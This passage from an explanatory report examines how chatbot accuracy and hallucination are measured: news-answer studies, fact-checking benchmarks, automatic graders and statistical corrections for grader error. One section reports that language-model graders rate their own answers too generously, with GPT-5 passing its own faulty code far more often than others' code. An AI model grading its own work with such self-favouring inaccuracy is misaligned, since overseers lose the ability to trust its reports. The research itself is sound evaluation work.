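The rules also depend on where the user lives. A voter in Scotland must show photo ID at a UK general election but not at a Scottish Parliament election, so "Do I need ID to vote?" has no single answer. Sometimes the law does not address a question. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it.

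Other replies repeat words accurately but mislead about who said them or how seriously to take them. ChatGPT said President Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the description came from his economy minister. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. For a question like "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", a tester can't write "yes" or "no" in the answer key. A good reply would explain who calls him one, who disagrees and what each side cites.

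### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU and the BBC relied on journalists' judgment instead of written reference answers. Their study involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, the broadcasters put 30 core questions, based on what audiences had searched for, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt also included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

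According to DW, the German international broadcaster, which took part, the journalists judged the replies against their own expertise and professional sources. In total, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 replies to the core questions. Each reply carried its date, and the organizers told the journalists to judge it by the facts on that day. They rated five things:

- **Accuracy**, including the accuracy of direct quotations.
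- **Sourcing**, or whether the cited sources support the claims.
- **Opinion and fact**, or whether the reply makes clear which is which.
- **Editorialization**, or whether the assistant adds a point of view that the source does not contain.
- **Context**, or whether a non-expert would get a complete and fair picture.

For each one, a journalist could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

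Journalists can catch errors that a short answer key would miss. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in prison before a British court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT's reply stated that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer called the reply "materially unfair" to the police force. The reply would still have matched an answer key that required only "the police have reopened the case".

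Overall, 45% of replies had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The last two columns below give the share of replies with significant issues, calculated from the EBU's published counts. The accuracy column excludes the separate question about quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
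|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did worst overall by a wide margin but had the fewest significant factual errors. Its main fault was its sources, which were often missing or did not support its replies. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%. Reading the 45% as the share of false replies more than doubles the study's figure for accuracy problems, and would probably lead readers to avoid the wrong assistant.

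Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported an even larger gap in a study by Forum AI. In that study, 90% of replies to questions about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

The study's average also depends heavily on its mix of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of replies about whether President Trump was starting a trade war.

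The BBC had run a similar study on its own a few months earlier, so the EBU compared the BBC's results from both rounds. The share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, even though the BBC had tested paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and with samples of 362 and 237 replies, that smaller fall could be due to chance. The questions had also changed between rounds.

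The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it has apparently not published a second international round. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures as it pressed for rules on AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The versions tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now far behind the best models, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants.

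### Can publishers grade their competitors?

One objection to the study is that the broadcasters compete for audiences with the assistants they graded. The study's foreword warns that assistants may be drawing readers away from publishers, and cites the *Financial Times*, which had lost 25% to 30% of its traffic from search. It also calls for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work and for regulators to consider action. A high error rate strengthens the case for these measures. One of the five grading criteria, editorialization, covers only how an assistant uses the reviewing broadcaster's own content.

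The organizers hid the assistant's name from the journalists reviewing its replies. This stops a reviewer from favoring ChatGPT over Gemini, but not from being hard on AI in general, because every reply came from an AI assistant. The choice of questions is a better defense. The organizers chose questions on which the most broadcasters had published something the assistants could use, and did not pick questions to cause mistakes. They also settled the questions well in advance, which left out many fast-moving stories. Assistants lost no marks for using other news outlets.

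Project teams then rechecked every significant issue to see whether the evidence supported it. This should have removed many false alarms, but the teams worked for the same broadcasters. They don't seem to have done the same for replies rated clean, so errors the first reviewer missed probably stayed in the results as correct answers.

The accuracy findings deserve the most trust because anyone can check facts such as who was Pope on May 28, 2025. Ratings for context and editorialization depend much more on the reviewer's taste. Which? is not a news publisher, and it also found many errors, with accuracy scores from 58% to 67%, though it used a different scoring method.

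The EBU could test for bias by mixing in unlabeled replies written by journalists in the same format. If the reviewers found significant issues in 30% of those too, the figure for the assistants would look much less alarming. The EBU acknowledges that all media organizations occasionally make errors of this kind, but it has no comparable rate for them.

### Writing the questions each day

Stanford researchers avoided outdated reference answers by using new questions every day when they audited six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, 2026). Each day, software collected the top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC services and wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per region about details such as figures, places and named sources. It then put the questions to the chatbots, which could search the web. This produced 2,100 questions and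 12,600 replies.

Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the regional services but only 79.3% for Hindi. These scores are inflated because the chatbots chose from a list of answers. When the researchers removed the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the audit, uses BBC articles as the source of answers to its same-day questions. The researchers chose the BBC partly because its standards are consistent across regions and the American public trusts it. They count a reply as correct if it agrees with the BBC article, which does not always mean the reply is true. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but a chatbot found an industry website that gave 10–12%, answered 10% and got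 no credit.

It is hard to call that reply a hallucination without knowing which figure is better. The researchers put 32.7% of the 1,497 wrong answers in this category, where the chatbot relied on a related source with different facts. Some of those answers were probably just wrong, but in other cases two respectable sources may have disagreed. It would be fairer to ask what the BBC reported, or to accept any figure that a reliable source supports.

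Relying on one publisher also puts some companies at a disadvantage. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its website, and a company that respects this can't easily retrieve the article that contains the answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its replies. The EBU's broadcasters could lift their own blocks for a test, but the Stanford researchers couldn't lift the BBC's.

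### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks language models the same questions every day and keeps checking the answers. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 after ten weeks of daily questions. It covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Full Fact's staff annotated by hand the repeated replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

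| Criterion | What Full Fact looks for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources, stated uncertainty, and opinion kept apart from fact |
| Timeliness | Current information, and awareness that knowledge may be stale |
| Consistency | The same answer over time and when the wording changes |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without spreading misinformation |

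The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Asking every day can reveal unstable answers that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 60 of 70 days, a tester who asks once has an 86% chance of seeing the right answer and missing the problem. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

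Consistent answers can be wrong when the facts change. If the government changes a benefit on a Tuesday, a chatbot that gives the same answer about it on Monday and Wednesday must be wrong on at least one of those days. Graders therefore need dated reference answers to tell a useful update from a random change.

Full Fact publishes its questions and reference answers, so a reader or an AI company can challenge them. But models may also learn them in training or find them through a web search. Full Fact could reduce this risk by keeping some questions private until it replaces them, as the makers of some medical benchmarks do. The 22 questions are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely, so the findings are more useful as a list of weaknesses to look for elsewhere.

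The benchmark followed a trial on harder material. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported asking chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. It asked before and after publishing its articles about the claims, and several models gave misinformation both times. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors. The errors after publication are more worrying, because by then a correction was available for the chatbots to find. But Full Fact had chosen claims that were likely to cause trouble, so the number doesn't show how often chatbots fail on ordinary questions.

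### Starting from a known falsehood

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with questions based on false claims already circulating. The reference answer can be much simpler, because the tester only has to know that the claim is false. It also usually stays correct for longer than a death toll or the name of a minister.

In August 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested how chatbots and search engines handle foreign propaganda. After Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. Abu-Fadel (2026) explains in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the testers turned this false claim into the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" They put 30 such questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reported in *We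 tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, which came from Russia, China and Iran, and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

The results of NewsGuard's regular monitoring depend heavily on how often chatbots decline to answer. The EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that the share of unanswered prompts fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, as chatbots gained web search. Over the same year, the rate of false information nearly doubled.

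To see how the two are connected, suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions based on false claims. It declines 31, repeats the falsehood in 20 replies and corrects it in 49. It then starts answering every question, as reliably as before.

| | Declines 31 questions | Answers every question |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the falsehood | 20 | 29 |
| Corrects it | 49 | 71 |
| Declines | 31 | 0 |
| False replies over all questions | 20% | 29% |
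| False replies over attempted answers | 29% | 29% |

The rate over all questions rises by 45%, although the chatbot is no less reliable when it answers. It also corrects 22 more falsehoods, which a headline about rising misinformation would leave out. A 45% rise is well short of doubling, so fewer refusals at constant reliability can't explain all of NewsGuard's increase. Either the chatbots became less reliable on the questions they already answered, or the questions they used to decline were harder.

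Another weakness of testing only false claims is that a chatbot could get a perfect score by contradicting everything. The EBU study includes an example of what this might look like. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Testers should also include surprising claims that are true, and report both the false claims a chatbot accepts and the true ones it rejects.

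Detecting a false premise is also different from giving the correct answer. A chatbot that tells a voter a deadline is wrong has helped a little, but the voter still needs the right one. The Stanford researchers altered one detail in some of their American news questions and measured the two abilities separately. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 detected 59% but answered 70% correctly, often because its search found the right facts anyway. GPT-5 answered only 19% correctly.

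Fact-checkers' published verdicts can also serve as reference answers. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers asked models to judge claims with and without summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best setup with the summaries scored 0.90 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.27 without them. The summaries presumably revealed PolitiFact's conclusions, so the high score shows that models can use a correction they are given, but not that they could have checked the claims themselves.

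### Generating the answers from a government website

Full Fact checks answers by hand, so it can cover only a few questions, but people ask about thousands of government rules. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) covers many more by using a language model to write both the questions and the reference answers. The subject is becoming more urgent in Britain, where the government announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic in January 2026 to build AI assistants for public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

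The CitizenQuery-UK dataset is based on 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5 72B generated questions and answers from each page, with the questions written as if by people of different ages, incomes and parts of the UK. The wording imitates posts from online forums, mostly Reddit. After the researchers removed faulty entries, 22,066 pairs remained. Reference answers average 499 characters, or roughly 80 words.

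An automatic grader checks each claim in a reply against the facts in the reference answer. The score combines precision and recall as LongFact's does, with *K* set to the number of facts in the reference answer. Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models without web search, using 7,355 of the questions for most models and 500 for OpenAI's ChatGPT models. The table shows six of the 11 models, including those with the highest and lowest average scores.

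| Model | Average score | Median score | Declined | Extra claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 87.3% | 92.3% | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 89.7% | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 81.0% | 95.6% | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 81.0% | 96.0% | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.5% | 85.7% | 1.4% | 5.7 |

"Extra claims" are the claims in a reply beyond the number of facts in the reference. ChatGPT 5.2's average is far below its median, so a minority of its replies must have scored very badly. For instance, if 15% of replies scored zero and the rest scored 95.6%, the average would be about 81%. The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, concludes from the uneven quality and low refusal rates that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions like these.

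But some of those low scores may reflect bad reference answers. Suppose a gov.uk page describes a payment available only in England and Wales, and Qwen writes an answer for a Scottish user that leaves out this limit. A model that correctly sends the user to the Scottish government would then score lower than one that makes the same mistake as Qwen. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, less than 0.5% of the total, so such errors could easily have been missed.

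Majithia and colleagues argue that government websites are the only authoritative source for these questions. This is mostly reasonable for income tax, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set many of their own rules on health, housing and education, and publish them elsewhere. The researchers also adjusted Qwen's instructions so that it wouldn't refer users to other authorities unnecessarily. That makes the answers easier to score, but a local council is sometimes the right place to ask.

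The scores are also surprisingly high for such long replies. For a reference with 10 facts, Claude 4.5 Haiku's reply would contain about 27 claims. Even if it covered all 10 facts with one claim each, its precision would be 37% and its score 54%. A score of 87% would require those 10 facts to support about 21 of the 27 claims.

Overlapping claims could explain this, because the recall formula counts supported claims without checking whether they cover different facts, but Majithia and colleagues found little overlap. Another possible explanation is that the grader, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, accepted claims that the reference did not contain. Haiku would then have received extra credit, which would be misleading if those claims were false. However, the researchers found that the grader's verdicts mostly agreed with human ones, which is evidence against this explanation.

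Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that gov.uk changes constantly, which makes the benchmark out of date "almost immediately after release", and they are developing software to update it periodically. The updates could replace an old tax rate with the new one, but they would not fix an answer that Qwen originally got wrong unless somebody compared it with the page.

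## How far can an automatic grader be trusted?

An automatic grader can check thousands of claims that nobody has time to check by hand, and it usually agrees with a person. This makes it useful for finding errors and spotting large differences between models. The hallucination rates it reports are less reliable, because even a fairly accurate grader can report a rate several times too high when real errors are rare. Testers can correct for this, but they need people to grade a sample of the same material.

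### From search excerpts to full texts

To test HALLUHARD's grader, two postgraduate students checked the claims in ten answers to research questions, just over 120 in total. The work took around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. Fan and colleagues check up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject, which would take about 125 hours at that pace.

Many researchers have used SAFE, the grader that Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues built for LongFact in 2024. It works in three steps:

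1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the short excerpts that come back, and uses them to write the next query.
3. After five searches, it decides whether the excerpts support the claim.

SAFE reads only excerpts of the pages it finds, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is elsewhere on the page. One answer cited a 2016 review for a statement about how leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, affect a rare decay. SAFE rejected the statement because the excerpts showed only that the review was a general one, although the full text discusses the effect explicitly. An ambiguous excerpt can also make a false claim look true.

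HALLUHARD's grader reads the sources:

1. **Extraction.** A model picks out claims that come with a citation.
2. **Search.** It plans a query, gets five candidate sources and usually opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It repeats this until it has enough evidence, up to five times.
3. **Selection.** Software keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. **Verdicts.** GPT-5-mini decides whether the reference exists as cited and, separately, whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web itself takes over.

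A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

The grader's instructions are strict. A legal citation with the wrong year fails even if the intended case is obvious, and partial support counts as no support. But the extraction step skips statements without a citation, so an uncited falsehood does not affect the rate.

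### Agreement with people

The table shows how often each grader agreed with the students' consensus, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| HALLUHARD's grader and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
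| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Reading full texts probably helps, since missing context explained about half of the cases where SAFE was wrong about the content and HALLUHARD's grader was right. But the sample is small, and the gap between 87.9% and 81.8% is only six or seven claims.

Most disagreements were about how closely a claim must follow its source. One answer credited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck with the advice to ask struggling students questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" HALLUHARD's grader rejected this because the book does not contain those questions, but the students and the OpenAI model accepted it as a fair application of her ideas. The students also disagreed with each other over such cases, because one wanted to see the claim's own terms in the source and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

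These figures cover research questions only. For law, Fan and colleagues asked one person to review 100 of the grader's decisions, and that person agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. The reviewer apparently saw each verdict before judging it, which may have encouraged agreement. In one case, the grader wrongly accepted a claim that a trademark ruling about the name "Fish-Fri" had set out a general rule on puns. The paper reports no human check for medical guidelines, so its medical hallucination rates depend on a grader that people have tested only in other subjects.

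An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on Korean fire-safety regulations, compared an automatic grader's marks with human ones. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers, about the same as for HALLUHARD. But the grader marked 37.9% of the answers wrong and the humans 28.0%, so the reported error rate was about ten points too high. The grader alone rejected 10.8% of all answers, and the humans alone rejected 0.9%.

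### Two methods and two sources in medicine

Combining two methods can make a grader stricter. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) uses a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. *FActBench* also prompts GPT-4o mini to check each claim against retrieved passages. Under unanimous voting, a claim counts as correct only if both methods support it.

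Eight people with a medical background scored 80 generated texts for factual correctness, with two people reading each text. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75. The table compares their average scores with the automatic scores.

| Task | Inference | Prompting | Unanimous vote | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research papers | 85.4 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 91.1 | 97.6 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
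| Answers based on supplied excerpts | 83.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers from memory | 31.6 | 88.2 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

Unanimous voting came closest to the experts' scores on the first three tasks, although it tied with inference on the third because prompting accepted every claim. On answers from memory, its score was half the experts' score. A unanimous vote can never accept more claims than the stricter method alone, so it helps when both methods are too lenient but makes the result worse when one is already too strict. Similar average scores don't prove that the experts and the graders rejected the same claims. Each task also had only 20 texts.

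Afzal and colleagues also had each method check claims against Wikipedia if it had rejected them after comparing them with the supplied document. This second check can only raise a method's score. For GPT-4o mini's answers based on excerpts, it raised the prompting score from 25.4% to 97.3%, but the inference score only from 77.7% to 78.2%. Some of the newly accepted claims were presumably true but not contained in the excerpts. Even so, adding Wikipedia raised the prompting score by 72 points, which is far more than any likely difference between models.

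For the same answers checked against the excerpts alone, the paper reports a unanimous score of 51.5%, meaning the share of claims that both methods accepted. That share cannot be higher than the 25.4% that prompting accepted. The 51.5% appears to be the average of the two methods' scores.

### Grading legal answers

Human marks in law vary so much that an automatic grader can match them on average and still be unreliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade open-ended legal answers, describes a German practice exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

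In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, the automatic grader differed from the average human mark by only 0.01 points overall, while the human reviewers' marks for the same answer were typically spread over 23.9 points. A stricter test measured whether the grader, GPT-5.4-mini, could replace a human reviewer, using the marks of the expert who had created the exercise as the standard. It passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by language models. There were too few reviewers to settle the question, but the failure matters because benchmarks mostly need to grade answers written by models.

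Graders may also be less reliable on facts than on outcomes. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a test in which models draft appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Their marks correlated with the automatic grader's at 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent with the reference, but at only 0.45 for factual consistency. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked models' answers to a Polish legal exam more generously than the examining committee did, and it overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current graders.

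Nagl found that writing a rubric for the particular task is the most effective way to bring automatic marks closer to human ones. Using several graders can also help. In *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), combining models to mark German exam answers raised agreement with human marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. But Nagl found no study testing whether automatic graders give credit for defensible answers that differ from the reference, and giving such credit is essential for unsettled legal questions. In the review, Nagl supports using rubric-based graders for benchmarks and student feedback, but says that an examiner should still read every script when a grade counts.

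### Do graders favor their own answers?

A model may grade its own answers too generously. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without labels showing which model had written each one.

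A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows four of the models.

| Grader | Places by which it ranked its own answer higher than others did | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
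|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other graders also tended to rank it first. Qwen3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other graders did.

Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The models may therefore be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than a name, in which case hiding the names would not prevent the bias. Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Ansari and colleagues cite another experiment in which long clinical answers got high marks even when paired with unrelated questions.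 Physicians have not finished reviewing the 620 sets of answers, so nobody knows yet which model's rankings are closest to clinical judgment.

Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for taste than a ranking, but models still favour their own answers when grading with them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models mark HealthBench answers. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a majority vote of five models did, after adjusting for each grader's overall leniency. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself nearly 11 more. Criteria about accuracy were less prone to this bias than those about communication and emergency referrals, which is somewhat reassuring for factual tests.

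The bias also appeared on programming tests, where software can check whether code meets each criterion. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On a test of following instructions, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Other studies found less bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while two older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), graders using a rubric showed no visible bias. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. The study included only one model from each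 company, so it can't rule out the bias elsewhere.

Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the bias, because it ranges from zero to several points. Choosing a grader from a company whose models are not in the test is safer, as is using graders from several companies and publishing their scores separately. HALLUHARD does neither, and uses GPT-5-mini to grade the whole GPT-5 family, including GPT-5-mini itself. Even an outside grader may be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research which found that graders also favor models that behave like them.

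### Correcting the reported rate

If testers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true hallucination rate from the reported one. They need two values:

- *Sensitivity* (*Se*) is the share of hallucinated claims that the grader flags.
- *Specificity* (*Sp*) is the share of sound claims that it passes.

Let *T* be the true hallucination rate and *R* the rate that the grader reports. The flagged claims consist of real hallucinations that the grader caught and sound claims that it flagged by mistake:

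*R* = *T* × *Se* + (1 − *T*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms that contain *T* gives

*R* = *T* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*),

and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (*R* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to automatic graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate the share of correct answers instead of the share of errors, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.

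Correcting for a grader's errors can change the measured hallucination rate a lot. Suppose a grader flags 20% of claims as hallucinations in both a legal test and a medical test of 1,000 claims each. It catches 85% of the hallucinations in both tests (its sensitivity), but it correctly passes 90% of the accurate claims in law and 82% in medicine (its specificity). The corrected estimates are about 13% in law and 3% in medicine.

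| | Legal test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really hallucinated | 133 | 30 |
| Hallucinated claims flagged | 113 | 25 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 87 | 175 |
| Reported rate | 20% | 20% |
| True rate | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The legal answers contain more than four times as many hallucinations as the medical answers, but the grader reports the same rate for both. With a specificity of 0.82, it would flag 18% of the medical claims even if all of them were sound. That specificity is realistic, since the grader in the fire-safety study had a specificity of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.97.

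The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader is then no better than chance and the denominator is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic grading in a deployed product, points out that without human data, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate, since the grader may be missing every error. Sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the reported rate, so a value measured on whole answers can't correct a rate for individual claims.

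### How large a sample do people need to grade?

People can estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity by grading a sample of claims without seeing its verdicts. Taking the human judgments as correct, sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims that the grader flagged, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 87% (95% confidence interval roughly 77% to 93%) and a specificity of 97% (roughly 91% to 99%).

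This uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. If the machine-graded set is very large, the formula that Lee and colleagues derive for the standard error becomes

√[(1 − *T*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *n*₀ + *T*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *n*₁] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1),

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of sound and hallucinated claims in the hand-graded sample. With 100 of each, the 95% interval is about 6% to 20% for the legal test above and 0% to 14% for the medical one. These intervals overlap so much that the testers couldn't be sure which subject was worse. With 400 of each, they shrink to about 10% to 17% and 0% to 8%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the sound claims, so a sample with fewer hallucinated ones would do almost as well. This helps in the medical test, where people would have to read more than 3,000 claims to find 100 hallucinations.

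People who have graded 200 claims by hand could also report those results alone. For the legal test, a random sample of 200 would give an interval of about 9% to 18%, which is narrower than the corrected one. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, if the true rate is 13%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 91% on both for the corrected estimate to be more precise than hand grading alone. They tested seven graders on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test. Hand grading may therefore be the better choice for estimating a single overall rate. An automatic grader is more useful for searching a large set of answers for errors that people can then confirm.

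Testers can't safely reuse a grader's sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) for another subject or model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers from two small models and calculated *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

| Subject | Grading Gemma 3 12B | Grading Qwen 2.5 7B |
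|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The correction divides by this number, so a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in the other figures by about 11. In one comparison, Fiedler used the same values for both models, and the corrected result showed, with high confidence, that the better model was worse. A fair comparison of legal and medical hallucination rates therefore needs a hand-graded sample for each model in each subject.

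The correction also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. The two students who judged claims for HALLUHARD disagreed about the content of 7.5% of them, and the physicians who marked HealthBench replies disagreed more often. Replacing a reviewer who accepts a paraphrase with one who rejects it changes the grader's measured specificity, and therefore the corrected rate, even though the model's answers are the same.

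## Can hallucination rates be compared between sectors and question types?

Published hallucination rates rarely show whether a model is less reliable in one sector than in another. Testers ask questions of different difficulty, count hallucinations by different rules, and allow models different tools. Any of these differences can change a rate more than the sector does. A fair comparison requires asking the same kinds of question in each sector under the same conditions, and few tests do this.

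### Law and medicine on HALLUHARD

HALLUHARD tests the same models in several sectors with a similar procedure, so it is a good source for comparing sectors. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is asked to cite a source for its factual claims.

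To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. The hallucination rate is the share of those claims whose source does not exist or does not support them. Programming replies seldom cite anything, so their rate is the share that contain at least one invented package, import or function.

The table shows the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. GPT-5.2 is the version that reasons before it answers.

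| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

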